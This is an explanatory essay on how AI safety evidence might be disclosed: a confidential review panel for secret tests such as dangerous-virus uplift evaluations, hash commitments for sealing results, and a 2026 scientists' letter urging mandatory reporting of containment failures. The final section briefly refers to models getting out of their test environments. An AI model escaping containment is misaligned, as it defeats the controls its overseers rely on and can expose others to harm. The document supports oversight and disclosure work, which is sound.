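In the restricted tier, authors must limit their claims to what the evidence others can examine will support. Suppose a company tests whether its model helps beginners make a dangerous virus, and will not show the test even to the panel. It could mention the test as background, but could not say that the test shows the model to be below the danger threshold or fit for release. The company keeps its secret but gives up the scientific credit, and nobody has to judge its motives.

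The panel would have five to seven members serving three-year terms. They would be academics with no recent funding from a leading AI company, staff of government safety institutes, and researchers from independent evaluators. A member would have to step aside if they had co-authored a paper with the submitters in the past five years or if a close relative worked for the company. Members would read the evidence in a secure environment that recorded who opened what, and then publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence supported the claim.

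Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a hypothetical panel that accepts a safety claim based on 2,400 secret test questions. But the panel also reports that the AI model used to score the answers disagreed with most human judges on about 8% of a sample, and that the test did not cover models working as agents. Readers would learn the test's main weaknesses without seeing any of the questions.

The system also includes a check on unnecessary secrecy. The panel could decide that material was not sensitive enough for the controlled tier and should be public. Authors could appeal, and if they lost but still refused to publish, the conference would label their claim as restricted.

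The trial version could handle only five papers per conference, which would take 200 to 300 hours of the panel's time. A company that disliked the rules could post its claims on its own website. The proposed hosts for confidential review include the American government's testing centre, which has stopped publishing its own research. Using several hosts in different countries would limit the damage if one government interfered. The biggest gap is that the rule penalises only unsupported claims, so it doesn't affect a company that discovers an alarming ability and submits no paper.

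### Sealing a result for later

A publisher can also use a hash to fix a text now and reveal it later, as Anthropic does with software flaws. An ordinary hash is not safe for short or predictable texts, however. Suppose an evaluator publishes only the hash of the sentence "The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts." An outsider who guesses the wording can calculate the hash of the same sentence with each number from 0 to 10 and see which one matches. A hash commitment prevents this by adding a random string:

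1. The evaluator writes the text, *m*.
2. Her computer generates a long random string, *r*, of 256 bits for example.
3. The computer joins the two and calculates the hash *c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*). H is a public procedure such as SHA-256, and ‖ means "followed by".
4. She publishes *c* somewhere that records the date and that she doesn't control, and keeps *r* and *m* secret.
5. When the reason for secrecy has passed, she publishes *r* and *m*.
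6. Anyone can now calculate H(*r* ‖ *m*) and compare the answer with *c*.

An outsider can no longer work out the sentence by guessing, because he would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) random strings for each version of it. The evaluator also can't change the 3 to an 8 later, because nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

A match proves that the text existed when the hash appeared and that nobody has altered it since. It does not prove that the text is true, that the test was any good or that the evaluator was right to withhold it. She could cheat by publishing the hashes of eleven sentences, one for each possible number of successes, and later revealing only the sentence that suited her. A public list of all her hashes would show that the other ten existed. She could still refuse to reveal any of the sentences, so she also needs a deadline.

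It may be most useful to seal the reasons for withholding along with the result. If a reviewer writes that criminals would probably use a finding within three months and that defenders need six, people can compare her forecast with events once she reveals it, giving her some of the feedback that secrecy normally prevents. An outside panel could also publish a hash of the report it examined, so readers could later confirm that the company released the same version.

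### Reporting containment failures

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) in response to the summer's break-ins. InfoCom later counted 499 signatures. The signatories want organisations to disconnect hacking-capable models from the internet by default, at least at first. They also want an international body to set standards for containing such models and to keep a record of failures. Organisations would have to tell this body about any security incident involving a containment failure, and the reports would eventually become public.

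Reporting privately first makes sense here, because a full account of how a model got out of its test environment might describe a security flaw in software that other developers are still using. But the letter sets no date for "eventually", so a report could stay secret long after everyone had fixed the problem. The body would also learn only about failures that companies had noticed.

The signatories think voluntary commitments are not enough, so governments would have to make reporting compulsory. That may be difficult. Days before the letter appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said the bloc's existing AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

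Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. If he is right, that is a reason to publish the reports, because other engineers could check their own systems for the same mistakes.
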